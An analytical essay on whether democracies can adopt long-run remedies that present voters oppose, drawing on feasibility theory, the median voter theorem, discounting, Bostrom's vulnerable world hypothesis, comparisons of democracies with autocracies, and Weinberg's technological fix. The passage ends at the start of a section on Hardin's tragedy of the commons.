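# Majority Support and Long-Run Problems: What Democratic Politics Can Solve and What It Leaves to Other Means

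## Majority support, political feasibility and the question at issue

A long-run problem is one whose remedy burdens people now and brings most of its benefits many years later, often to others. Climate change is the usual example, and pandemic preparedness and public debt raise the same difficulty. A government can respond with a political remedy, a binding collective decision such as a law, tax or treaty that changes what people may do or must pay. Scientists and engineers can sometimes offer a technical remedy instead, which is a device or method that reduces the problem without first changing what most people want or do. For example, a cheap solar panel cuts the emissions of a household with no interest in the climate. Economists, political scientists and philosophers disagree about how much a democracy can achieve through political remedies when the people who would bear the burden are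 also the voters.

One position in that dispute rests on an argument in three steps:

1. A democratic government can adopt a policy, and keep it, only with majority support.
2. Some long-run problems have solutions that a majority will never support, because they cost present voters too much.
3. So those problems need other remedies, technical ones above all.

If the argument is sound, campaigners who try to win voters over to such solutions are wasting their effort, and the money should go to laboratories. But voters who reject one solution may accept another. A country that would reject a fuel tax might accept an efficiency standard for cars, so the rejection of one measure does not show that politics cannot solve the problem. The conclusion also assumes that somebody can find a technical remedy and that nobody will have to vote for it. Finally, the claim that a policy "needs" a majority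 can mean several things.

### What a policy needs

Majority support means that more than half of the people concerned prefer a policy to its alternative. A referendum applies this definition almost literally, since a measure passes if more than half of those who vote choose it over the status quo, but most national policies are never put to a referendum.

In an election, voters choose a government and take its policies as a bundle. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, modelled a democracy in which parties devise policies purely to win votes, and the party that wins a majority controls everything the government does until the next election. Even such a party can pass measures that most people dislike. Suppose three separate groups, each a fifth of the electorate, strongly want different measures, and everyone outside each group mildly dislikes the measure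 it wants. A party that promises all three measures can win 60% of the vote, although 80% of voters oppose each one. As Downs observed, people with an intense interest in a policy are more likely to vote on that policy alone, so a government seeking votes has to pay them extra attention.

In a legislature, a bill needs the support of a majority of members, not of voters. Silva (2019) points out in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that a health-care bill in the United States becomes law if most Representatives and most Senators approve the same text and the president signs it. Members who defied their constituents may well lose their seats afterwards, but the law will have passed.

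The weakest requirement is toleration. Regulators, courts and central banks routinely make decisions that the public never votes on, and those decisions stand unless opponents become strong enough to reverse them. A rule that 35% of people like, 25% dislike and 40% have never thought about lacks majority support but may still last for decades.

The requirement a policy must meet depends on the decision rule, which settles whose consent is needed. Rules differ between countries and between subjects within a country, where a simple majority may pass a budget but a constitutional amendment takes two-thirds. The political theorist Alan Hamlin, in E-International Relations' *Political Feasibility*, argues that people who call a policy politically infeasible are often describing the political system rather than the policy. Changing the voting system makes some new policies feasible and usually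 makes some old ones infeasible. Two studies cited in Congleton's *The Median Voter Model* (2002) found significant policy differences between representative and direct democracies, which is evidence that the rule matters in practice. People also choose the rules themselves, a subject the economists Buchanan and Tullock pioneered in *The Calculus of Consent*. A reformer without a majority under one rule can therefore try to move the decision to a body that uses another, although the move may also need someone's consent.

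### Feasibility by degree

The claim that voters will *never* accept a solution is about political feasibility, meaning how likely a policy is to pass and to last if people try to bring it about. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith complained that nobody had explored the concept systematically and proposed two tests, which Hamlin quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). The first is a yes-or-no test that excludes any outcome that conflicts with a hard constraint, one that nobody can breach under any circumstances. The second ranks outcomes by how probable they are, given the soft constraints, if the agent in question tries to bring them about. Soft constraints can apply more or less strongly and can vary from place to place.

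Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, put the two ideas into symbols. Let O be an outcome and A an action open to some person or organisation. O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if at least one such action gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0 for some A.

Its degree of feasibility is its probability given the best action available:

SF(O) = P(O | best A).

The hard constraints are logic, the laws of nature and some temporary limits, such as the absolute ceiling of a budget. The soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural, and include other people's motivation.

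On this account, a majority's refusal to support a policy is a soft constraint. It makes the policy less likely to pass, sometimes reducing its chances to almost nothing, but people can work to change it. Lawford-Smith's examples are the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, both of which would once have looked hopeless. These cases show that hostile opinion can give way, but not that it usually does, since the reforms people remember are the ones that succeeded.

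Whether a reform is feasible also depends on who is trying to bring it about. In Lawford-Smith's example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia's success depends on Kim's choice. A minister who wants a fuel tax is in Australia's position, and should treat hostile voters as part of the circumstances and plan around them. The voters are in Kim's position, because nothing prevents them from voting for the tax. In an earlier thesis, *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, Lawford-Smith (2010) drew the moral conclusion that citizens' unwillingness to support a reform does not release them from a duty to support it.

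Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, does not accept the division into hard and soft limits. He treats political will as a resource like money or administrative capacity. A society has a limited stock of each, and converting one into another uses up resources, so there are hard limits on motivation too, even if nobody can say exactly where they lie. Ordinary speech fits this view. When the former Indian civil servant Prodipto Ghosh said in 2012 that it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, Ghosh was talking about economic growth, and plainly not about the laws of physics. Silva replies that hard limits on motivation can exist alongside soft ones. The United States has the resources to run a fairer and more efficient health system, given that Britain and Switzerland have better and cheaper ones. The obstacle is the hostility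 of some voters, politicians and interest groups, which persuasion or bargaining could overcome.

I think both can be right, but a defender of "never" would have to show that no persuasion, redesign or compensation within reach would shift the majority, and a poll of present opinion cannot show that. Guillery makes a related point in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*. Proportional representation is feasible in the United Kingdom in the sense that the British could live under it without any change in their natures. It is infeasible if one holds the present electoral system fixed, because that system gives most seats to large parties with no interest in replacing it. Similarly, in much disagreement about what voters will accept, one side holds today's opinions, prices and policy designs fixed while the other lets them vary.

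Technical remedies also vary in feasibility. Hamlin separates what the laws of science permit from what people at a given date know how to do: space flight was always possible in principle but out of reach in the early twentieth century. A vaccine that doesn't yet exist may likewise be out of reach for now, and the research that might produce it takes money from other good uses. Lawford-Smith mentions proposals to make the Sahara fertile with artificial rain clouds, which face a hard constraint for as long as nobody has the technology and resources to produce the clouds. Someone who gives up on persuading voters and turns to a technical remedy may therefore exchange a soft constraint for a hard one. Whether this is wise depends on the chance of changing enough minds and the chance of making the technology work in time, but the three-step argument includes an estimate only of the first.

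### The median voter theorem

The best formal support for the claim that policy follows the majority is a theorem that the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948. It concerns the median voter, the voter in the middle when voters are ranked by how much of a policy they want. Congleton illustrates it with three people choosing where to have lunch. Al wants to spend $5, Bob $10 and Charlie $20, and each prefers prices closer to his own favourite. Bob is the median voter. A $10 lunch beats a $5 lunch with the votes of Bob and Charlie, and it beats a $20 lunch with the votes of Bob and Al.

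*Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) sets out the proof for larger groups, which is hardly longer. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, are ordered by their favourite level of the policy. The median voter prefers their own favourite to any lower level, and so does everyone whose favourite is higher, which makes at least (n + 1)/2 votes, a majority. The same reasoning works against any higher level, so no other level can beat the median voter's favourite in a straight vote.

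Aldrich lists the conditions for this result in *Duncan Black*. Preferences must be single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite level and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it. Anyone must be free to propose anything at any time, and voting must always be between two options. Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no winner. In another of Congleton's examples, Al ranks three policies III, II, I; Bob ranks them I, III, II; and Cathy ranks them II, I, III. III beats II, II beats I, and I beats III, each by two votes to one, so a committee could keep replacing one policy with another indefinitely.

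A second dimension causes similar trouble, as when a climate law leaves open both how strict the limits are and who pays for them. A median position then exists only if voters' preferences are arranged very symmetrically, which Aldrich calls exceedingly rare. Requiring a larger majority can restore some stability. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) gave conditions under which the mean voter's favourite policy cannot be beaten if a challenger needs 64% of the vote.

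Downs extended the idea from committees to elections. If people vote for whichever of two candidates is closer to their own view, the candidate closer to the median voter wins, so both have a reason to move towards the middle. But Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two Party Convergence*, argues that a careful reading of Downs does not support the simple prediction that the parties converge, and that we should generally expect the two parties to stay apart.

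Despite this, the theorem has a decent record. Congleton cites research in which a single dimension accounts for 80 to 90% of recorded votes in the US Congress, and judges the model a good first approximation in areas where the median voter can credibly understand and care about the policy. That condition is a significant limitation for problems whose effects are remote and hard to follow. The theorem also supports the three-step argument less than it first appears to. A policy can pass without being the median voter's favourite if it beats the alternative, as the $5 lunch beats the $20 one. The median voter's favourite also changes with income, information, ideology and the price of the policy. Because the theorem describes where policy settles for given preferences, it can't be used to predict whether those preferences will last.

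### Counting heads and summing benefits

A majority can also reject a policy that is worth its cost. Economists usually judge this by cost-benefit analysis, which approves a policy when its total benefits exceed its total costs. They value the benefits by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for them. For example, five voters might be willing to pay at most 0, 20, 50, 80 and 200 for a protective measure whose cost they would share equally.

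| Most the voter would pay | Net gain at 60 each | Net gain at 50 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −60 | −50 |
| 20 | −40 | −30 |
| 50 | −10 | 0 |
| 80 | +20 | +30 |
| 200 | +140 | +150 |
| Total: 350 | +50 | +100 |

At 60 each the measure costs 300 and brings benefits of 350, so it passes cost-benefit analysis. It gets two votes out of five and fails. If the price drops to 50 each, the middle voter just breaks even, and assuming that people vote yes whenever the price is no more than they would pay, the measure gets three votes and passes. (Three out of five is 60%, which would still fall short under a two-thirds rule.)

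When costs are shared equally, cost-benefit analysis compares the price per head with the *mean* willingness to pay, here 70, while a majority vote compares it with the *median*, here 50. If the price falls between the two, voters reject a measure whose benefits exceed its cost. Raising the highest figure from 200 to 2,000 would increase the total benefit to 2,150 without changing any votes. A majority can also approve a measure that costs more than it is worth. If three voters would each pay 60 for something, two would pay nothing, and it costs each voter 50, it passes by three votes to two, although it costs 250 in total and provides benefits worth 180.

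Congleton notes that, in general, elections decide policy by votes rather than by willingness to pay, and adds that voters with strong feelings might be able to compensate the rest. That is possible here, because at a charge of 60 each the two winners gain 160 in total and the three losers lose 110. Alternatively, the government could charge the five voters 0, 10, 40, 70 and 180, which would still raise the full 300 and leave four of them better off and the fifth no worse off. The majority rejected a flat charge of 60, and it would be a mistake to conclude that it rejected the measure itself.

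Both tests can be criticized as guides to what a society should do. The voter who would pay 200 may be willing to do so only because they are rich. And the people with the most to gain from a long-run remedy may not have been born yet. They would then have no vote and no money to offer, and would count only as far as the five present voters care about them.

### Four answers

One view is that the three-step argument is broadly right: voters limit what politics can do, and technology must do the rest, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg hoped when he promoted the "technological fix". Another is that voters' present interests already justify most important measures, so few of them depend on sacrifice for distant generations. Scholars of policy design tend to answer that reformers can build support, even for measures that a majority rejects at first. The most radical reply is that majority support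 does not decide policy. This claim depends on studies of policy responsiveness, the degree to which government policy follows public opinion.

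## The view that voters will not accept some long-run solutions

Voters can have sensible reasons for turning down a long-run policy, even one whose benefits are much larger than its costs. Suppose that a measure costs each voter 100 now and returns 300 in 40 years, both in today's prices. Most people discount the future, which means that they count a later benefit for less than the same benefit today. To a voter who discounts at a rate of r a year, the return is worth

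300 / (1 + r)^40

today. This is more than 100 only if r is less than about 2.8%.

The voter must also believe that future governments will keep the promise. If they give it a 50% chance, the expected return falls to 150, and the measure is worth its cost only if r is less than about 1.0%. A voter need not be cynical to estimate the chance at 50%. A country that votes every four years holds ten elections in 40 years, and a 7% risk of repeal after each one leaves the policy with about a 50% chance of surviving. The philosopher John notes in *Representing future generations* that new leaders have often repealed their predecessors' policies, including institutions set up to protect future generations.

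Some voters will die before a long-run policy benefits them, and some of the benefit may go to foreigners. The second-to-last row of this table includes a voter's two-thirds chance of living another 40 years, and the last row also includes the effect of sending half of the policy's benefit abroad.

| What the voter expects | Expected return on 100 | Highest discount rate at which the voter breaks even |
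| --- | --- | --- |
| The full 300 for certain | 300 | 2.8% |
| A 50% chance that governments keep the promise | 150 | 1.0% |
| The same, with a two-thirds chance of living to collect | 100 | 0% |
| The same, with half the benefit going abroad | 50 | None |

Benefits to people not yet born have the same effect as benefits to foreigners, unless the voter cares about those future people. A voter with grandchildren may well care, but would have to value their gains quite highly to make up for the losses in the last two rows.

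Even the voter in the first row might be right to refuse. An investment that earned 4% a year above inflation would turn 100 into about 480 over the same period, so they could save the money, leave it to their children and do better than the policy would. (This assumes that money can make up for the damage, which may not be true of a drowned city.)

Randers, who teaches climate strategy at the Norwegian Business School, thinks in *The tyranny of the short-term* that most voters discount far more heavily than this. He says they support the market rates that economists recommend, perhaps 5 to 10% a year. At 5%, the 300 is worth about 43 today, and at 10%, less than 7. His example is a 15-point plan from 2006 to cut Norway's greenhouse gas emissions by two-thirds by 2050 with known technology. It would have cost each Norwegian 250 euros a year in extra tax for about a generation, equivalent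 to raising income tax from 36% to 37%. Randers says that a vast majority opposed it and that most would rather have spent the money on things like another weekend's shopping in London.

If a country as rich and equal as Norway won't pay 1% of its income, other countries are unlikely to. But Randers cites no poll or vote to show that Norwegians rejected the plan. Most of the benefit of Norway's cuts would also have gone to people outside Norway, so a refusal could reflect reluctance to pay for foreigners as much as impatience. John reports wide agreement that people discount the future but almost no agreement on how much. Experimenters have tried to separate impatience from doubt that a promised benefit will arrive.

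### Where the majority is the obstacle

People who hold this view apply it to several kinds of problem, including some in which majority opposition is not the main difficulty.

**Pension finance** comes closest to the calculation above, because most of the costs and benefits stay within one country. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay today's pensioners. If a pension is worth 45% of the average wage and there are three workers for each pensioner, each worker pays 15% of their wages. With two workers, each pays 22.5%. The blogger sguzman, in *Intergenerational Extraction in Liberal Democracies*, cites OECD figures showing that in 2024 every member country except Israel had a birth rate below about 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population steady. Future pensioners will therefore have fewer workers to support them.

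To keep a pension fund solvent, a government can raise contributions, cut pensions or make people retire later. All three hurt people who can vote now, and a 60-year-old has little to gain from a fund that is solvent in 40 years, so a majority may well stand to lose. But John says the evidence on whether older voters make politics more short-sighted is extremely unclear, and thinks any effect is probably small. Governments have also passed pension reforms, often by phasing in the losses.

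The benefits of emissions cuts spread across the world. Suppose a country with a hundredth of the world's people spends 100 per voter on cuts, and each 100 produces benefits of 300, shared equally among everyone alive. If the country acts alone, each of its voters gets back 3, which is a loss at any discount rate. If every country makes the same cuts, each voter pays 100 and receives 300. The same majority could therefore reject the cuts as a national policy but accept them as part of a treaty that other countries will keep. Much of the difficulty is in getting governments to make such a treaty and obey it.

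The political scientist Roger Pielke attributes voters' resistance to the price of energy. In 2010 he proposed an "iron law of climate policy", which holds that when policies for economic growth conflict with policies for cutting emissions, growth wins every time. *The Iron Law of Climate Policy* gives the example of Steven Chu, who argued in 2008 that US petrol should cost $9 or $10 a gallon but told the Senate in 2012, as President Obama's energy secretary, that he no longer held that view. Pielke also cites a University of Chicago poll in which only 52% of Americans would support paying $1 a month to combat climate change and 28% would not. At $10 a month, supporters and opponents were about equal.

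These figures show that willingness to pay is low, but an even split at $10 a month is not a settled majority against paying. Pielke accepts that governments can price carbon within limits. The World Bank counted more than 70 carbon-pricing schemes, which raised over $80 billion in 2021. Pielke observes that such schemes are easier to adopt in richer places and where energy depends less on carbon-heavy fuels, and that the price has to stay modest. Without a figure for "modest", any price that voters tolerate is consistent with the law, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

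A bill can also fail without voters having rejected it. Reason's *Can the Climate Be Fixed?*, a review of Pielke's book, treats the Obama administration's push for cap and trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, as an example of the law. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2009, but it died in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes out of 100 to proceed. Aldy, in *Mobilizing Political Action on Behalf of Future Generations*, finds a longer pattern in which the first President Bush, Clinton and Obama all announced targets for US emissions and no substantive policy followed.

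Some governments have made large cuts in greenhouse gases through programmes that did not begin as climate policy. Driesen (2019) lists programmes that together cut emissions far more than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, including Brazil's biofuels programme, Britain's switch from coal to gas and the worldwide phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals. These examples support Pielke's advice to look for measures that appeal for other reasons, but they also show that political decisions can cut emissions substantially without requiring voters to make a sacrifice for the climate.

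Governments also have little electoral incentive to prepare for unlikely disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each year, there is a 96% chance that it will not strike during a four-year term. Voters will therefore usually see no benefit from preparations before the next election, and no harm if the government skips them. John attributes the severity of the COVID-19 pandemic partly to this sort of neglect. Even after a disaster, attention fades. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports that a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found people less concerned about infectious disease than in 2022.

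An issue has low salience when it weighs little with people as they vote, which is different from people opposing it. A vaccine stockpile needs only a modest budget and the public's toleration, and people who have never heard of it are unlikely to protest against it. The obstacle is mostly that politicians get little credit for preparing.

The economist Mancur Olson explained how **concentrated losses** can defeat a policy that most people would gain from. Suppose that closing coal mines costs 10,000 workers and owners 20,000 each, a total of 200 million, and benefits ten million other people by 50 each, a total of 500 million. Each person in the coal group has 400 times as much at stake as each person who gains, and the group is small enough to organise. Each of the ten million will get the 50 if the mines close, whether or not they campaigned for it, so hardly any of them will campaign.

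Randers estimates that the world could solve climate change by moving about 2% of its workers and 2% of its capital equipment from dirty to clean production. The people in the dirty industries fight for their jobs and profits, while the majority stays passive. In the coal-mine example, the winners could compensate every loser and still be 300 million better off. Randers proposes guaranteeing displaced workers an income until they find new jobs, but he thinks the majority would refuse to pay for it. He also admits that most voters side with the coal industry because clean energy costs more in the short term, so Olson's mechanism is not the only obstacle in the case of coal. Where it is the only obstacle, a majority would pass the policy in a referendum, and a reformer's task is to get the passive majority to take part.

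**Remedies that intrude on private life** may meet resistance even when they cost little money. Low fertility is an example. Israel had 2.87 children per woman in 2024, which shows that a rich democracy can have a high birth rate without compulsion, but nobody knows how to reproduce that elsewhere by law. A government can offer parents money or childcare, but if it tried to force people to have children, voters would presumably reject that. Most people would say the majority was protecting a right, so it would be odd to count the refusal as a failure of democracy.

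### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Mass surveillance is a harder case, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that survival could depend on it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he regards that difficulty as luck.

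The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most unpopular crimes, no institution can reliably solve the worst problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. A few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

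Persuasion is a poor defence against people who would use a new weapon to blow up cities. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe, and Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. Practically everyone already agrees that nobody should blow up cities, but society would still lack a way to stop the few who would do it anyway.

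Bostrom illustrates such a system with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears around their neck a tag with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when the software detects something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Voters' willingness to trade privacy for security depends heavily on the question they are asked. In a YouGov poll (2025), 42% of Americans said they would sacrifice personal privacy if it reduced crime and terrorism, up from 35% in 2017. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) found that 62% thought technology companies had a greater duty to protect their customers' data than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 20% thought the opposite. Half of the Americans in AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some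 rights is needed* (2023) said that giving up rights and freedoms to fight terrorism was never necessary. However, The Durango Herald reported an eight-country poll for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which majorities in every country approved all 21 proposed measures against extremism, including monitoring phone calls and emails. None of these polls covered anything as intrusive as a compulsory camera, but they suggest that fear can change what a majority will accept.

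Bostrom also thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support a policy that imprisoned a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such clear evidence, the public may never be willing to act. But the surveillance system would take many years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days before the catastrophe. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but voters would then have to accept it before seeing the danger, and any later government that wanted to oppress them would have a powerful tool. So the main obstacle is that a majority would probably agree too late. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger of tyranny, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

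### Porter and Gibbons on ignorance, irrationality and short-termism

A more general form of the view is that democracies handle all remote and complicated dangers badly. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, apply it to existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. Most such risks are individually unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates they use, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in a billion from a stellar explosion, but about one in six from all causes together.

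Porter and Gibbons ask how well democracies make decisions in general, because nobody can compare political systems by how well they have handled extinctions. They find three defects. First, voters are ignorant because one vote almost never changes the result, so a voter who studies politics does all the work and gets almost none of the benefit. Second, voters are irrational for a similar reason, since reasoning carefully about politics takes effort and moderating their opinions may lose them friends. Third, elections reward politicians for visible benefits before the next vote and let them leave the burdens to people who can't yet punish them. Many politicians also rely on money from organisations that want quick results.

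One reply draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a large group is almost always wrong. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters are right even 50% of the time on many important questions, and add that measures against existential risk are seldom on the ballot.

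They also doubt that reform would be enough. Constitutional protection for future generations, or extra votes for the young, might make voters care more about the future without helping them understand it. They think more highly of legislative chambers made up of citizens chosen by lot, because members could take time to hear experts and deliberate, but the proposals usually give these chambers little more than advisory powers.

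Porter and Gibbons state their conclusion in terms of John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they would be in it or which generation they would belong to. Such people would not want earlier generations to have gambled with their existence. Porter and Gibbons argue that these people would therefore have a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to drop equal voting rights from the requirements of justice. Societies could then experiment with giving more power to well-informed voters or filling the legislature by lottery, while keeping freedom of conscience and the other liberties on Rawls's list.

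Porter and Gibbons conclude only that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises existential risk. They say they do not know which system would do better, or even that democracy would do worse. They have the same doubt about every other single system, so their conclusion is little help to someone deciding whether to trust voters with a particular problem. They compare the choice to betting on a race after seeing one horse hobble past with three legs in casts. Avoiding that horse makes sense if the others are probably sound. But people have also seen how some of the other political systems perform, and Porter and Gibbons accept that most existing non-democracies would also have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier version of COVID-19.

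Voters' ignorance of a problem is also poor evidence that they will refuse a solution. Someone who has never thought about asteroids has no fixed opinion on asteroid defence, so a government could probably pay for it without losing many votes. Ignorance better explains why voters do not demand such policies.

### Do autocracies plan further ahead?

Randers calls a temporary "enlightened dictatorship" over critical areas of policy the most obvious solution. He credits China's government with clear success on poverty, energy and climate, though he thinks such a dictatorship is unrealistic in the West. Scholars still dispute whether climate change could ever justify "authoritarian" emergency powers. In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies to Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, who firmly reject the idea. The case for such powers depends partly on whether rulers who don't face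 elections actually use that freedom to plan ahead.

*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) concludes that autocrats probably have not. It uses data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019, averaged by decade, and combines six indicators into a score for "long-term benevolence". Three indicators concern public goods: whether government spending serves the public or favoured groups, and how equally people get good education and health care. The other three concern public debate, such as whether leaders give reasons for important changes and respect counterarguments. The score is the statistical component that best captures what the six indicators have in common, and it accounts for about two-thirds of their variation.

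In the 2010s, 19 of the 20 highest-scoring countries were democracies (all but Singapore), and 19 of the 20 lowest-scoring were autocracies (all but Paraguay). After adjusting for factors such as geography, religion and legal history, Millemaci and colleagues estimated that democracy raised the score by 0.74 to 1.57 standard deviations, depending on the decade. They also tried to isolate democracy's effect by using historical influences on it, including how suitable a country's land is for irrigation and its exposure to the medieval Church. Those estimates were generally larger, but the researchers warn that the method rests on assumptions that others could question.

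They then looked for a class of unusually far-sighted dictators. Economic growth varies more among autocracies, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points against 1.8 among democracies, so a few have grown very fast. If benevolent rulers were responsible, some autocracies should also have had outstanding scores for long-term benevolence. But at every score, the share of democracies above it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. Millemaci and colleagues infer that fast-growing autocracies probably grew because their rulers saw some advantage in it for themselves.

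The score is the weak point because respecting counterarguments comes more naturally to leaders who face an opposition, so half of the indicators may favour democracies from the start. The paper's reply is that these indicators vary widely among autocracies, that most of its results survive with fewer indicators, and that a rise in the score tends to precede a rise in public investment. Even so, good schools and clinics benefit people who are alive now, and a government could provide both while neglecting dangers a century away.

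Jamie McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index comes closer to measuring the interests of future people. *Doing Justice to the Future* describes it as a combination of nine national statistics for 120 countries, including forest loss, carbon footprint, savings, child mortality and fertility. FDSD, a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, reports that in an updated version 21 of the top 25 countries are democracies and 21 of the bottom 25 are autocracies. Roman Krznaric's *Intergenerational Solidarity Index*, which plots the scores against a measure of liberal democracy, mentions China as an autocracy that may provide well for future generations but finds that most do not. In openDemocracy, Krznaric accused admirers of benign dictatorship of citing the best policies of China and Singapore while ignoring Saudi Arabia, Russia and Cambodia. Wealth may explain part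 of the pattern, since rich countries are more often democratic and can afford to save more and protect more children.

Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Economic, Human Development, and Climate Impacts of Democracy*, reviewed research since 2010 and concluded that democracy improves economic growth, health, gender equality and peace, but they found mixed results or no effect for inequality, poverty, corruption and education.

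Lindvall and Karlsson (2024), in *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus*, reviewed 72 studies and found that democracies tend to adopt more climate policies and laws, but that the evidence linking democracy to lower carbon dioxide emissions is weak. Economic growth, income distribution, energy sources and corruption matter considerably more. None of the studies gave evidence that autocracies perform better. These comparisons are of little help in judging the liberal non-democracies that Porter and Gibbons would like to see tried, but they are strong evidence against the assumption that a government will plan further ahead once it stops answering to voters.

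An autocrat who wants to cut emissions also has to get the policy carried out. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* argues that autocracies may efficiently produce policies based on scientific evidence, but often have more trouble than democracies finding out whether local officials are enforcing them.

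## The view that technology can replace agreement

If neither voters nor autocrats reliably accept sacrifices for the distant future, engineers might make those sacrifices unnecessary. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, made the best-known case for this view. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project, and he had professional reasons to like the idea. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, describes how he lobbied to continue Oak Ridge's reactor work in competition with a laboratory near Chicago. Weinberg ended his main article on technological fixes by asking the government to set its laboratories to work on social problems. His examples of such fixes are specific enough to check against what happened later.

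### Fewer people to persuade

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, gave two reasons why social problems are harder than technical ones. One is that nobody can say exactly when a social problem is solved, such as when a city's air is clean enough or its transport convenient enough. In a longer lecture from the same year, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, he pointed out that a hydrogen bomb either goes off or doesn't. Failure is clear in engineering too, although it cost about a billion dollars to show that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth building.

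The other reason is that a technical project needs far fewer decisions than solving a social problem does. On Weinberg's account, a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society. Solving it requires persuading them to give up something they want now for a gain that seems remote, and to keep doing so. President Kennedy, by contrast, decided almost alone to send a man to the moon. Each scientist on the atomic bomb project had to choose whether to take part, but did not have to choose again before every experiment.

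Weinberg's definition of a technological fix included both remedies that spare people from changing their attitudes and devices that make a social problem easier to solve. The second standard is modest, since a device that only made agreement easier to reach would meet it.

Water was his most detailed example. Southern California was short of it, and a reformer might have asked people to water their lawns less or to live somewhere wetter. Weinberg preferred to make more water. Separating a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours of energy, which he thought very large reactors might eventually supply at 0.15 cents each. The energy would then cost at least

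3 × 0.15 = 0.45 cents.

Cities such as Los Angeles already paid 20 to 25 cents per thousand gallons, which left about 19 cents for building and running the plant, moving the water and covering the energy that a real plant wastes. Weinberg had little doubt that huge nuclear desalting plants would be built on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. But the backers of the Los Angeles plant abandoned it in 1968 as its estimated cost rose. Israel now gets most of its drinking water from the sea, but it uses membranes rather than giant reactors, and getting there took decades longer than he expected. His calculation showed that a low price was physically possible, but not that engineers could reach it in the time he predicted.

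Weinberg called the intrauterine device, or IUD, probably the most important new fix. A woman who takes the pill has to stay motivated every day, but she needs to accept an IUD only once. Weinberg reported that India's government was contributing five million a year and hoped to reduce births from 20 million a year to 13 million. He also borrowed the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's example of a safer car, which protects people who go on driving badly.

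Weinberg even claimed partial success for technology against poverty and war. He argued that mass production had taken a century to supply enough goods for everyone, but had done so without the revolution that Marx thought inevitable. The hydrogen bomb meant that a leader who started a large war had perhaps a 50% chance of being killed as a result. Weinberg thought this had done more for peace than religious leaders who urged people to love their neighbours.

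Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes were incomplete. He called them "metastable", a term from physics for something that is stable until disturbed strongly enough, and said that they tend to replace one social problem with another. Under the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb, an attacker still had a large advantage, and poor nations would not accept their poverty for ever. He proposed more technology in response: civil defence to reduce the damage from an attack, and desalting plants to grow food in dry countries, at about $4 billion a year.

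He also conceded that somebody has to take political action to put a fix into effect. Technology "will never replace social engineering", he wrote, but it would give reformers more options and more time. So the person most associated with the technological fix did not accept the strong form of the three-step argument, in which technology replaces political agreement when voters refuse it.

Critics have been harsher. Johnston quotes the historian Thomas Hughes as saying that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". But historians applied the label "technological fix" to these cases in retrospect, and people rarely use it for technologies that worked, such as sewers, which improved hygiene.

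### Hardin and the commons

Two years after Weinberg's article, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that some problems have no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that needs new techniques from the natural sciences but little or no change in people's values, which is almost the same as Weinberg's definition of a fix.

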